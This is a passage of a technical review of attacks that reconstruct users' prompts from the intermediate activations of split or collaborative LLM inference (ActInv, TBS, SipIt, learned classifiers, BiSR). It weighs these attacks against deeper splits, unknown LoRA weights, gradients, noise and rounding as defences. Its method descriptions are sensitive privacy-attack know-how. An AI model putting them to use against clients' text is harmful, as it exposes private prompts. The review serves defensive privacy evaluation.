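*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks for a server that knows the weights. The simpler one, Embedding Recovery, starts with every embedding at zero, adjusts them all until the activations match, and picks the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to each result. It is almost the same as ActInv, which was published a year earlier, but by default it measures the mismatch by mean squared error instead of cosine distance and runs for 50,000 steps instead of 2,000.

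Embedding Recovery sometimes produced embedding vectors much longer than those of real tokens, so Dong and colleagues tried a penalty too. Theirs compares average properties of the guessed embeddings with those of random samples from the embedding table, instead of pulling each guess towards its nearest token. They leave it off by default.

Their second attack, Token Basis Selection (TBS), is meant for deeper layers. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, to find a set of directions at right angles to one another that span the token embeddings. The attacker adjusts a weight for each direction instead of each number in the embedding:

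$$\hat{v} = \varphi(zB), \qquad \varphi(u) = \frac{5}{\pi}\arctan(u),$$

where the rows of $B$ are the directions, $z$ holds the weights for one token, and $\varphi$ acts on each number separately and keeps it between −2.5 and 2.5.

Dong and colleagues say that TBS has a search space 30 times smaller than that of the softmax method, which needs a score for each of Llama-3's 128,000 tokens, whereas TBS needs 4,096 weights per token. Embedding Recovery and ActInv also adjust only 4,096 numbers per token, the size of an embedding in this model. TBS rotates the coordinates without reducing their number, because $B$ is a square matrix with 4,096 independent directions. Apart from the bound, the attacker can therefore reach any embedding, although Fan and Wang describe TBS as a search over "a restricted vocabulary subspace".

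Dong and colleagues' explanation for why TBS works at depth is incomplete for the same reason. They found that the gradients of Embedding Recovery reached a magnitude of $10^{12}$ at layer 8, while those of TBS stayed close to their values at shallow layers, and they attribute this difference to the change of basis. But that change only rotates the coordinates, which doesn't alter the length of a gradient, so the difference must come from something else that changed along with the basis. The arctangent flattens out for large values, which shrinks their gradients. TBS also starts from small equal weights instead of zeros, and the optimiser scales each coordinate's steps separately, so it takes a different path after a rotation. Nobody has separated these effects.

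Dong and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Attack | Activations taken after layer | Token F1 (%) | Prompts recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| TBS | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2 |
| TBS | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7 |

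At layer 8, which attack does better depends on the metric. Embedding Recovery gets more tokens right overall than TBS, but it makes at least one error in nearly every prompt. In one, for example, it puts a fragment of Swedish at the start of the date 2/2/2017. TBS recovers almost half of the prompts perfectly but does badly on others.

TBS also handles long inputs. It recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 86.9%.

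### Training a predictor

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, replace the search with a classifier. The attacker runs their own texts through the client layers to collect activations whose tokens they know, then trains a small network to predict each token from its activation. They don't need to know the weights, as long as they can run text through the layers and see the resulting activations.

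The classifier classifies each activation separately. This works because an activation depends much more on the token at its own position than on earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, the fourth activation changed a great deal and the later ones only slightly, although they also depend on the fourth word. Activations for the same token therefore form clusters, which a classifier can learn to tell apart.

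When trained on texts similar to the target's, the classifier recovered more than 90% of the tokens at every layer tested in four models. BERT, one of the four, leaked the most. Left-to-right checking wouldn't work on BERT because its attention runs in both directions, but the classifier doesn't depend on the direction of attention.

The classifier does worse on text unlike its training data. Using activations from deep inside GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens from other Wikipedia text but only 61% from a set of questions. About a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in training. Luo and colleagues placed each missing token after 256 random sequences of other tokens and added the resulting activations to the training data. Accuracy on unfamiliar text typically rose by about 20 points and came close to that of a classifier trained on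 that kind of text.

That version needs about 30 times as many queries, which matters if the attacker pays for them. A third version can work with as little as one example per token. It labels the target activations that are clearly closest to one token's examples, trains a classifier on them, and repeats the process. It then uses a language model to fill the remaining gaps from the five nearest candidates. In early layers, it recovered more than half of the tokens.

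Other researchers trained models to write out the whole text instead of naming one token at a time. These attacks tend to capture the meaning but lose the details. When Luo and colleagues tested one such attack, Vec2Text, on sentences with names and dates, it recovered 15% to 32% of the tokens from Llama-3.2, while their own classifier recovered 81% to 92%. Qu and colleagues got a similar result on long airline reviews, where the better of two generators reached 22.8%. They suggest that a generator uses the activations only at the start and then drifts from them as the text gets longer.

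One advantage of generators, though, is that some don't need activations. The server in split inference also sees the model's answer, and on the 479 short prompts above, Dong and colleagues report an F1 score of 75.9% for a generator that uses only that answer. A client could therefore hide its activations perfectly and still reveal much of a short prompt through the answer.

### Why plain matching works in one study and fails in another

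Fan and Wang conclude that prompt inversion is easier than earlier work suggested, because ActInv scores about 99% with neither a penalty nor a check. The same basic method scored 38.5% in the ablation by Qu and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in more than depth, distance and starting guess:

| | Plain matching in Qu and colleagues | ActInv in Fan and Wang |
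|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-65B | Qwen3-8B |
| Blocks to invert | 60 | 5 |
| Distance | Squared Euclidean | Cosine |
| Starting guess | Random | Random rows of the embedding table |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Text | Airline reviews | General questions |
| Score | Share of correct tokens in the right position | Mean of precision and recall |
| Result (%) | 38.5 | 99.5 |

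The scoring can't explain much of the gap. ActInv's ROUGE-L on the same model and questions is 0.98, so nearly all of its tokens are also in the right order.

Depth is the most likely explanation. When Dong and colleagues applied Embedding Recovery to layer 16 of the 32-layer model, its F1 score fell to 7.6%, compared with 87.9% at layer 8. The layer 16 test also used only 200 of the prompts and a higher learning rate, but neither change seems large enough to explain a drop of 80 points. Dong and colleagues blame exploding gradients, while Qu and colleagues blame the growing number of local minima.

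Depth probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Embedding Recovery scored 88% after only two layers, eleven points below ActInv after five. The rest could come from the model, the distance function, the starting point or the scoring, which Dong and colleagues did by counting matching tokens with the tokeniser of a different model, Llama-3. None of these studies varies one factor at a time. Running ActInv on Llama-65B through 5, 20 and 60 layers, once with each distance function, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

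Until someone runs it, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Fan and Wang's. Plain matching is enough when the client runs a few blocks, as is usual in split inference. The evidence doesn't show that the penalty and the checking are unnecessary for a machine far down a chain of participants.

### The head-to-head test

Fan and Wang ran ActInv and four other attacks against Qwen3-8B with five blocks on the client, using AlpacaEval prompts and one RTX 4090 graphics card. SipIt was so slow that, for its comparison with ActInv, they cut each prompt to 10% of its length, about four tokens on average, and reran ActInv on the shortened prompts.

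| Attack | Prompts | Mean of precision and recall (%) | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Luo and colleagues | Full | 43.08 | 0.22 |
| TBS of Dong and colleagues | Full | 88.32 | 7.43 |
| Penalty and checking of Qu and colleagues | Full | 98.48 | 9.59 |
| ActInv | Full | 99.52 | 7.20 |
| SipIt | Cut to 10% | 99.69 | 4.92 |
| ActInv | Cut to 10% | 99.65 | 0.78 |

ActInv scores highest on full prompts, one point above the attack by Qu and colleagues. At this depth, the penalty and the candidate checks don't improve on plain matching, though they added 50 points at 60 layers.

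SipIt and ActInv are effectively tied. If the test used all 805 prompts, they contained about 2,900 tokens after the cut, so a difference of 0.04 points is about one token. SipIt's mistakes are odd, because it should recover everything when there is no noise, as it did for Nikolaou and colleagues even on models with 4-bit weights. Rounding, the tolerance for a match or how tokens were counted may explain the missing 0.3 points.

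The two lower scores call for more caution. The classifier's 43% is less than half of what Luo and colleagues report in their own tests. Fan and Wang label it A1, the name of the basic version. That version needs training texts similar to the target's, but their account of the comparison doesn't say what they trained it on. AlpacaEval has only about 29,000 tokens in total, while Luo and colleagues recommend around 200 examples of every token in the vocabulary. Fan and Wang didn't test the version that adds examples for missing tokens, which would have been a fairer comparison.

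TBS may also have been at a disadvantage. A TBS step takes about as much computation as an ActInv step, since both run the guess through the client layers and back. The two attacks took almost the same time, 7.43 and 7.20 minutes, so TBS probably ran for about 2,000 steps. Dong and colleagues use 50,000 by default and saw improvement up to step 20,000 or 30,000 in deep layers. A shorter run may be enough at five blocks, and 88% is better than their result for layer 8 of Llama-2, but the test doesn't show how well TBS can do at its best.

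### How much faster is ActInv?

Fan and Wang call ActInv "substantially more efficient in practice". Its advantage over TBS is 14 seconds in more than seven minutes, or 3%, and its advantage over the attack by Qu and colleagues is 25%. Once trained, the classifier is over 30 times faster than ActInv, though that figure excludes the time spent collecting data and training.

ActInv's large speed advantage is over SipIt, which took 6.3 times as long on four-token prompts. SipIt's time of about 80 seconds per token is realistic, since Nikolaou and colleagues measured 55 seconds per token on a different model of the same size, using a data-centre graphics card. If the time per token stayed constant, SipIt would need about 49 minutes for a full AlpacaEval prompt, compared with seven minutes for ActInv.

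Fan and Wang also give a theoretical reason for the difference. The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so $T$ steps of ActInv on $n$ tokens cost on the order of $Tn^2$. SipIt runs a prompt of one token, then two, then three, and so on, which adds up to

$$T\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + n^2) \approx \frac{T n^3}{3}.$$

For four tokens, the sum is 30, compared with 16 for ActInv, so by this argument SipIt should take about twice as long. That doesn't explain a factor of 6.3, so most of the difference must come from how many steps each attack needs and how well each program uses the hardware.

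Storing intermediate results, a common programming technique, also removes the theoretical gap. The activations of the tokens already recovered don't change when the attacker tests the next one, for the same reason that left-to-right checking works, so a program can reuse their stored results and compute only the new token. Testing a token at position $j$ then takes time on the order of $j$ instead of $j^2$, and the total is about $Tn^2/2$. SipIt could also test many candidates at once, which graphics cards do well.

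ActInv, SipIt and the attack by Qu and colleagues are about equally accurate against a shallow split with no defence, and ActInv is the simplest to run. Adding the check that the other two use would take ActInv little extra computation. Testing ten candidates at each of 36 positions takes 360 short runs through the client layers, while ActInv's search takes 2,000 forward and backward runs over the whole prompt. If none of the ten candidates matched, the attacker could use SipIt for that token and then return to testing candidates at the next position.

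## What must the attacker know, and does a deeper split protect?

ActInv gets near-perfect scores when the attacker has the exact weights of the client layers and only has to invert five blocks. A client could try to remove the first advantage by retraining its layers in private, or the second by running more of the model itself.

### Attackers without the exact weights

Attackers differ in how much they know about the client layers:

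1. The vendor of a split inference service normally has their exact weights.
2. Some attackers have the public weights of the model the client started from, but not the changes the client made by fine-tuning it.
3. Others have the weights of a related model and can run their own texts through the client's layers to see how the activations differ.
4. The least informed have no weights at all and can only run texts and look at the activations.

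Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so most people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + PR.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $P$ is $d \times r$ and $R$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is small. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 8$, $P$ and $R$ together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 67 million in $W$. Fine-tuning adjusts only $P$ and $R$.

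Qu and colleagues consider a client who runs such a model through collaborative inference. Every participant has the public weights, but the client gives each one the LoRA matrices for its own blocks only. A malicious participant must therefore reconstruct the text through blocks whose LoRA matrices it has never seen. The attack estimates the text and the matrices in turn:

1. Set $P$ and $R$ to zero, which leaves the public model, and reconstruct the text as if the public weights were exact.
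2. Hold that text fixed and adjust $P$ and $R$ by gradient descent, so that the text's activations move closer to the observed ones.
3. Reconstruct the text again with the adjusted weights, and repeat.

On Guanaco-65B, a chatbot made by fine-tuning Llama-65B with LoRA, the attack recovered 85.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 88.4% on Llama-65B itself, where the attacker knew every weight. It fully recovered 59.3% of names and keywords on Guanaco-65B and 66.1% on Llama-65B. On two fine-tuned models with 30 billion parameters, it recovered about 90% of tokens.

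It isn't clear that estimating the LoRA matrices contributed anything to these results. If $G$ is the gradient of the mismatch with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = G R^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R} = P^\top G.$$

Qu and colleagues describe an attack that starts with $P$ and $R$ both at zero. Both gradients are zero there, so neither matrix would ever change. LoRA training normally avoids this by starting one of the two matrices at random values. Either their program did the same, or the 85.4% comes from the public weights alone. Their main results don't include a run that skips the second step, which would have shown which explanation is right.

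Even with a better starting point, one prompt can't determine the matrices. When $d$ is 8,192, a 100-token prompt gives the attacker 819,200 numbers to match. Rank-8 matrices for only one weight matrix in each of 60 blocks contain 7.9 million values, so the attacker can easily find values that make a wrong text fit. This doesn't protect the client, though, because an attacker without the LoRA matrices still read most of the text, whatever the second step did.

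### When a related model isn't close enough

Dong and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. Their attacker has the weights of Llama-3-8B, while the target is a model derived from it, either a medical version that a third party fine-tuned or Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained further. The attacker can run texts through the target and see the activations of its middle layer.

The attacker first has to find out which public model the target was derived from. For each candidate, they train an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild that model's activations. Activations from a derived model resemble those of its parent, so the parent's autoencoder rebuilds them with little error. In a test with derivatives of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, this method identified the parent almost perfectly.

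Next, the attacker trains their copy of Llama-3 to imitate the target's activations on about 9,500 general prompts, then runs TBS, the attack that searches in rotated coordinates, on the imitation. On long mental-health prompts, the best token F1 scores were 43.4% for the medical model and 30.8% for Llama-3.1. With the exact weights of Llama-3 and the same learning rate, TBS scored 90.6%. Imitation raised F1 on coding prompts from 18.6% to 29.6% for the medical model, but it barely helped for Llama-3.1.

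The gap is three points in one study and more than 45 in the other, probably for several reasons. The target models may have moved further from their parent than Guanaco did. How each attack chooses tokens also matters. TBS looks for embeddings that reproduce the observed activations through slightly wrong weights, so the embeddings absorb the difference between the two models. It then takes the nearest token without checking it. The attack by Qu and colleagues runs candidate tokens through the layers, and the right one only has to match the activations better than the other candidates.

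Attackers who know no weights can do better than this. Dong and colleagues trained T5, a translation model, to turn activations back into text, adding a component that converts the activations into a form it can process. On prompts that averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training data, it reached an F1 score of 96.9% and recovered 61% exactly. When they trained it on activations from Llama-3.1 and applied it unchanged to Llama-3, it still scored 78.6% on the mental-health prompts. On coding prompts, which differed more from its training data, it scored only 40.6%.

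A trained decoder therefore tolerates changed weights better than TBS does, but it depends more on having seen similar text. The classifier of Luo and colleagues, which also needs only queries, depends on similar text too. For either attack, the attacker must be able to run their own texts through the client's layers, which is easy if the vendor ships the same layers to every customer. If a client has retrained its layers and never lets anyone else use them, the attacker has to use the public weights instead.

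### Recovery at different depths

The client's other option is to run more blocks before sending anything. Fan, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 blocks. Without a defense, their attack was too accurate to show much difference between depths, so they tested depth with half of the activation entries set to zero.

| Blocks on the client | AlpacaEval precision (%) | AlpacaEval recall (%) | iCliniq precision (%) | iCliniq recall (%) |
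|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.76 | 98.89 | 99.91 | 99.60 |
| 3 | 99.34 | 96.95 | 99.58 | 98.48 |
| 4 | 95.79 | 91.05 | 98.38 | 95.33 |
| 5 | 92.92 | 85.53 | 96.91 | 91.18 |
| 6 | 86.09 | 77.05 | 93.76 | 85.20 |
| 7 | 77.74 | 69.82 | 86.81 | 75.81 |

Precision on the general questions falls by 22 points between two blocks and seven, and it falls faster at the deeper splits. Much of that drop comes from depth and the missing entries acting together. With five blocks and no defence, precision was 99.83%, slightly higher than with two blocks and half the entries removed. The table therefore shows that a deeper split makes this attack more sensitive to a disturbance, but not how much depth protects on its own.

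Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest that each extra block discards information about the input and makes the search harder. The injectivity theorem counts against the claim that information is lost, at least for undisturbed activations. The information is still there, but it may be harder for a search to find.

Qu and colleagues tested much greater depths without a defence. They divided the 80 layers of Llama-65B among three, four or five participants and attacked from each position in the chain. Token accuracy fell from 93.2% after 16 layers to 91.0% after 32, 89.9% after 48 and 87.5% after 64, or about one point for every eight layers. The share of names recovered in full fell more, from 77.3% to 65.5%. Depth weakens plain matching a great deal, but a client that relied on it would have to run most of the model, and a better attack would still recover nearly nine tokens in ten.

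For TBS on Llama-2-7B, recovery doesn't fall steadily as the split gets deeper. Dong and colleagues report F1 scores of 82.6% at layer 8, 69.1% at layer 16, 75.3% at layer 24 and 56.0% at layer 32, the last. At layer 16, the attack often replaced English words with Russian or Korean ones. It also stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while at layer 24 it improved for another 10,000. Dong and colleagues don't know why. Even at the last layer, the attack recovered 4% of the short prompts without error.

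### Why these results don't form one curve

Comparing scores across the three studies would wrongly suggest that a deeper split leaks more. ActInv scored 77.7% at seven blocks (25% of the model), TBS scored 86.88% on a 4,112-token prompt at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B (50%), and the third study reported 87.5% at 64 layers of Llama-65B (80%). The scores rise with depth whether it is measured in layers or as the share of the model that the client runs.

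The three numbers measure different things. The ActInv figure is an average precision for short questions, on a small model with half the activation entries missing. The TBS figure is the F1 score for a single long medical prompt. The Llama-65B figure counts only tokens in the right position, and that attack also used a second language model.

Results also vary widely when the attack and relative depth stay the same. Halfway through the model, TBS scored 69.1% on short prompts to Llama-2 and 97.9% on the longest mental-health prompts to Llama-3, with a learning rate and distance function chosen for the task. On long coding prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, it scored 99.8% and recovered 64% of the prompts exactly. Dong and colleagues suspect that extra terms in Qwen's attention layers make it easier to invert, but they didn't test this. The attacker's settings can affect the score more than dozens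 of extra layers. On the mental-health prompts, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered the F1 score from 90.6% to 78.5%, twice the drop that Qu and colleagues found between 16 layers and 64.

### A controlled comparison on GPT-2

Politis and Pappas kept the model, texts and attack fixed while separately varying the split depth, the attacker's weights and the available signals. They split the twelve-layer GPT-2 after its third or sixth layer and trained it on 128 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker then tried to reconstruct 256 other passages, using either the client layers' exact trained weights or only the public GPT-2 weights.

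Their attack uses a regression in place of a gradient search over embeddings:

1. Run 32 public passages through the attacker's copy of the client layers and fit a linear map from the activations back to the token embeddings.
2. Apply the map to each observed activation and list the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings.
3. Build the text from left to right, recomputing the activations of each candidate and always keeping the two partial texts that match best.

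A second version of the attack also uses the gradients that the server returns during training. It tests the same number of candidates, but from the second position onwards it uses the gradients to choose half of them. Politis and Pappas repeated everything with ten separately trained models and two random seeds for the attack, so each row below summarises 5,120 reconstructions.

| Split after layer | Attacker's weights | Tokens, activations only (%) | Exact documents, activations only (%) | Tokens, with gradients (%) | Exact documents, with gradients (%) |
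|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39 | 43.13 | 98.29 | 55.51 |
| 3 | Trained | 97.81 | 51.41 | 98.72 | 66.13 |
| 6 | Public | 94.20 | 13.71 | 97.38 | 37.77 |
| 6 | Trained | 94.81 | 20.23 | 98.27 | 58.55 |

Moving the split from the third layer to the sixth lowers token recovery by about three points for an attacker with public weights and no gradients, but it cuts the share of passages recovered exactly from 43% to 14%. A deeper split therefore does much more to prevent exact recovery than to hide the content, and it requires the client to run half of the model.

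Knowing the trained weights instead of the public ones raises token recovery by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, which supports the idea that checking candidates lets an attack tolerate slightly wrong weights. Training used only about 4,000 tokens of text, and more would presumably widen the gap. Some attacks depend more on accurate weights. SipIt, which Politis and Pappas implemented themselves and limited to 128 steps per token, recovered 98.1% of tokens at layer six with the trained weights and 95.2% with the public ones.

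In another of their GPT-2 experiments, with activations rounded to 8 bits, a linear map without candidate checks beat a crude baseline by 92 points after one layer, 69 after two and only 2 after three. This drop doesn't show that depth alone protects, because rounding at the third layer also ruined the model, multiplying its perplexity by more than 50. Without rounding, the attack with checks recovered 97% of the tokens at the same depth.

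### What the gradients add

During training, the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct next token $y$. Suppose the model scores each token $i$ by multiplying its embedding $e_i$ with the final activation $h$, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\, e_i - e_y .$$

The embedding of the correct next token appears in the gradient with a minus sign. The gradient changes as it travels back through the server's blocks, but enough of this signal survives to suggest candidate tokens. An attacker who used only the gradients recovered 24% of tokens when GPT-2 was split after layer three and 50% when it was split after layer six. The later split probably helps this attacker because the gradient passes through fewer blocks.

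A deeper split during training thus weakens the signal from activations but strengthens the signal from gradients. With public weights, moving the split from layer three to layer six lowered token recovery by 3.2 points when the attacker had no gradients, but by only 0.9 points when it had them.

At layer six with public weights, giving the attacker the gradients raised token recovery from 94.20% to 97.38%. The gain of 3.17 points, calculated before rounding, has a 95% interval of 2.72 to 3.64, which is above the two-point threshold that Politis and Pappas set in advance. When they gave the attacker the gradients of a different passage, recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly lower than with no gradients. The gain therefore comes from the information about the text in the gradients.

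The same gradients nearly tripled exact-document recovery, from 13.71% to 37.77%. A small gain per token has a large effect because exact recovery requires all 32 tokens to be correct. If token errors were independent, the expected rate of exact recovery would rise from 15% to about 43%.

Both versions of the attack often get the first token wrong, which lowers the actual figure. No earlier position predicts that token, so the gradients can't help recover it. In the other 31 positions, the gradients cut errors by nearly three quarters, from about 1.4 per passage to 0.4.

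Distorting the gradients that the attacker sees doesn't help much either. Politis and Pappas added Gaussian noise as large as the typical gradient entry, and the attack still recovered 96.83% of tokens. It recovered 96.38% when they rounded the gradients to 4 bits.

The value of the gradients also depends on how well the attack works without them. With the trained weights at layer six, SipIt reaches 98.1% from activations alone, while the other attack needed gradients to reach 98.3%. An attacker who observes only inference never receives gradients, but may hardly need them with the exact weights and a better search.

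## How much Gaussian noise does the attack survive?

A client that can't keep its weights secret or run more of the model can still disturb the activations before sending them. In the Gaussian noise defence, the client adds a separate random number to every entry of $H$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j + \xi_j, \qquad \xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\tilde{h}_j$ is the vector that the server receives for token $j$, and $\xi_j$ is the noise. The entries of $\xi_j$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so their typical size is the standard deviation $\sigma$. The server can't subtract the noise because only the client knows it.

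Adding noise takes almost no extra computing. Fan and Wang measured 1.03 seconds per thousand tokens for all of the client's work on an RTX 4090, and nearly all of that time went into running the client layers. The main drawback is that noise degrades the answer, because the server's blocks have to work with the same noisy activations as the attacker. Noise is therefore a useful defence only if some level of it prevents reconstruction while leaving the answer usable.

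### Why a noise level means little on its own

In GPT-2, each activation has 768 entries, so noise with $\sigma = 1$ has length about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. This noise changes an activation of length 280 only slightly, but if the activation has length 2.8, the server receives almost nothing but noise.

The ratio of the two lengths is therefore more informative than $\sigma$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma \sqrt{d}}{\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

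Random noise in hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the cosine similarity between the clean and the noisy activation is about $1/\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the length of the noise divided by the length of the activation. The similarity is 0.995 when the noise is a tenth as long as the activation, 0.71 when they are equally long, and 0.10 when the noise is ten times as long.

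Activation vectors differ in length between models, between layers of one model and even between tokens of one prompt, so the same noise level can disturb one model's activations much more than another's. Neither Fan and Wang nor Qu and colleagues report these lengths alongside their noise levels.

The labels are ambiguous too. Fan and Wang call their noise levels variances in one place and intensities in another. If 0.1 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.32 rather than 0.1. Qu and colleagues write of "the variance $\sigma$", although $\sigma$ normally stands for the standard deviation. The two readings give the same amount of noise only at level 1. Below, "noise 0.1" repeats the number that each study gives.

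### What noise does to the attack and to the answers

Fan and Wang added noise to the output of the client's fifth block and ran ActInv as before. To measure utility, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the split model's answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The utility column below is the mean of these five grades on AlpacaEval's general questions.

| Noise level | Qwen3-0.6B precision (%) | Qwen3-0.6B utility | Falcon3-1B precision (%) | Falcon3-1B utility | Qwen3-30B precision (%) |
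|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.81 | 3.16 | 96.36 | 2.47 | 99.39 |
| 0.001 | 99.73 | 3.14 | 95.84 | 2.45 | 99.34 |
| 0.01 | 99.39 | 3.07 | 95.76 | 2.15 | 99.73 |
| 0.1 | 94.53 | 2.64 | 95.57 | 1.98 | 96.92 |
| 1 | 3.63 | 0.54 | 78.72 | 0.53 | 8.65 |

Fan and Wang report no utility scores for Qwen3-30B under noise or for any model without a defence, so the baseline has to be the lowest noise level.

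Falcon3-1B is the clearest case against noise as a defence. Noise of 0.1 lowers its utility by a fifth and the attacker's precision by less than a point. At noise 1, the model's answers are worthless, but the attacker still gets nearly four in five tokens right. On the medical questions of iCliniq, noise of 0.1 lowers Falcon's utility from 2.28 to 1.42, while the attacker's precision stays at 97%.

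For Qwen3-0.6B, both the attack and the model's answers fail somewhere between noise 0.1 and noise 1. At 0.1, precision is five points lower than without a defence, but recall is twelve points lower, at 86.77%, so precision alone understates the damage to the reconstruction. The results for Qwen3-30B are similar. The attack still works at 0.1, with a recall of 92.36%, and fails at 1.

Larger activations in Falcon probably aren't the whole explanation. If Falcon's activations were larger, the same noise would be relatively weaker, but it should then also have damaged Falcon's answers less, and at noise 1 they are as bad as Qwen's.

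In one of Fan and Wang's examples, the prompt is a question about why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies or roller coasters while others avoid them. At noise 0.1, the attacker recovers the question almost word for word, and the model gives a sensible answer about fear and excitement. At noise 1, the reconstruction is a string of unrelated fragments in several languages, and the model discusses whether an investment will be profitable.

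GPT-4o's grades are imprecise. For Qwen3-0.6B, the accuracy grade rises from 2.05 at the lightest noise to 2.49 at noise 0.01, then falls to 2.10 at noise 0.1. Noise should not make answers more accurate, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. Qwen's average drops at noise 0.1 only because the other four grades all fall.

Fan and Wang conclude that noise strong enough to protect the prompt also destroys utility. Their Falcon results support this well, but their Qwen results are inconclusive because the noise levels rise by a factor of ten, and the attack's precision falls from 94.5% to 3.6% between the last two, 0.1 and 1. At noise 0.3, the attacker might recover only half of the tokens while the answers remain tolerable, or precision and answer quality might both have collapsed already. Testing half a dozen more levels between 0.1 and 1 would settle the question for Qwen.

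Noise of 0.01 or less does not protect privacy in any of the three models. It changes the attack's results by about a point, because it rarely moves a guess close enough to a wrong token for the attack to pick that token.

### Other attacks under noise

SipIt, which tests one token at a time, does no better than ActInv. Fan and Wang compared the two on Qwen3-8B at noise 0.1, with each prompt cut to a tenth of its length. The mean of precision and recall was 90.63% for SipIt and 90.65% for ActInv. Without noise, both had scored above 99.6%.

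SipIt accepts a token only if it matches within a small tolerance. Noise pushes even the right token outside that tolerance, so the attacker has to widen it or choose the closest token in the whole vocabulary. Fan and Wang don't say which they did, and a badly chosen tolerance could make SipIt look weaker than it is.

The ActInv score also needs checking. The mean of precision and recall for Qwen3-0.6B on full prompts at noise 0.1 is (94.53 + 86.77) / 2 = 90.65, which matches the score for Qwen3-8B on shortened prompts to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence, or the number may have been copied from one experiment into the other, in which case the comparison with SipIt mixes two models.

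Qu and colleagues tested noise in a chain of participants running Llama-65B, where each participant adds its own noise to the activations before passing them on. They also tested rounding each activation to fewer bits, which changes it without randomness.

| Disturbance | Token accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the answer, scored by Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 4.8 |
| Noise 0.1 | 87.7 | Not stated |
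| Noise 1 | 79.5 | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9 | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9 | 28.3 |

Gaussian noise at level 1 triples the perplexity and lowers the attacker's score by nine points. On these figures, rounding to 8 bits protects the prompt about as well and does less harm to the text. Only rounding to 4 bits prevents most of the recovery, but it also badly damages the output.

Noise 1 did far more damage on Qwen3-0.6B, where it cut precision to under 4%, than on Llama-65B. The activations deep inside Llama-65B may be much larger than those after Qwen's fifth block. The candidate checking in Qu and colleagues' attack may also be less sensitive to noise than taking the nearest embedding. Neither explanation has been tested, because nobody has run both attacks on one model at the same noise level. Llama's 79.5% and Falcon's 78.7% at noise 1 are probably close by coincidence, given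 how much the two experiments differ.

Thomas and colleagues, who also recover prompts one token at a time, report that their attack stays effective against several defences that add noise or shuffle the activations. Their own defence, Cascade, instead divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties so that no single party receives the whole sequence.

### An attacker who trains on noise

ActInv treats noisy activations as if they were clean, but an attacker who expects noise can prepare for it. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an attack called BiSR.

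BiSR targets fine-tuning with a U-shaped split, in which the client keeps both the first and the last layers. The server knows only the public weights that the client started from. The attack has three steps:

1. A small neural network, trained on other texts, turns the activations into a first draft of the client's text.
2. The attacker adjusts the draft until it explains the gradients that the server received during training.
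3. The attacker then adjusts it again by activation matching, using cosine similarity as ActInv does.

To cope with noise, Qin and colleagues replace the network in the first step with several, which they call experts. They train each expert on activations with a different amount of noise. Another network, the gate, uses each incoming activation to set the weight of each expert's output. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance how much noise the client adds.

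The attack also uses activations from three blocks beyond the split, which the server can read because it computes them itself. Fine-tuning with noise trains the model to suppress the noise as it passes through the blocks, so the input is easier to recover from the later activations. This may not work in ordinary split inference, where the model has not been trained with noise.

Qin and colleagues tested the attack on questions and answers about everyday physical tasks, using Llama-2-7B with the first six and last five of its 32 blocks on the client. They describe the noise as Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and more frequent extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same variance. In the table, a lower privacy parameter means more noise, the attack scores are ROUGE-L in percent, and the last column is the fine-tuned model's perplexity on test data.

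| Privacy parameter | Network trained without noise | Experts trained on noise | Experts, then gradients | Experts, gradients, then activation matching | Model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31.6 | 55.1 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 31.8 |
| 5.5 | 19.0 | 45.8 | 68.5 | 58.9 | 49.4 |
| 4.0 | 7.6 | 26.7 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 269.1 |

Training the attack network on noise adds between 19 and 27 points to its score at the seven noise levels tested. At the lowest level, the ordinary network scores 32%, while the one trained on noise scores 55% from the same activations without using gradients. Someone who tested the defence only against the ordinary network might wrongly think the text fairly safe.

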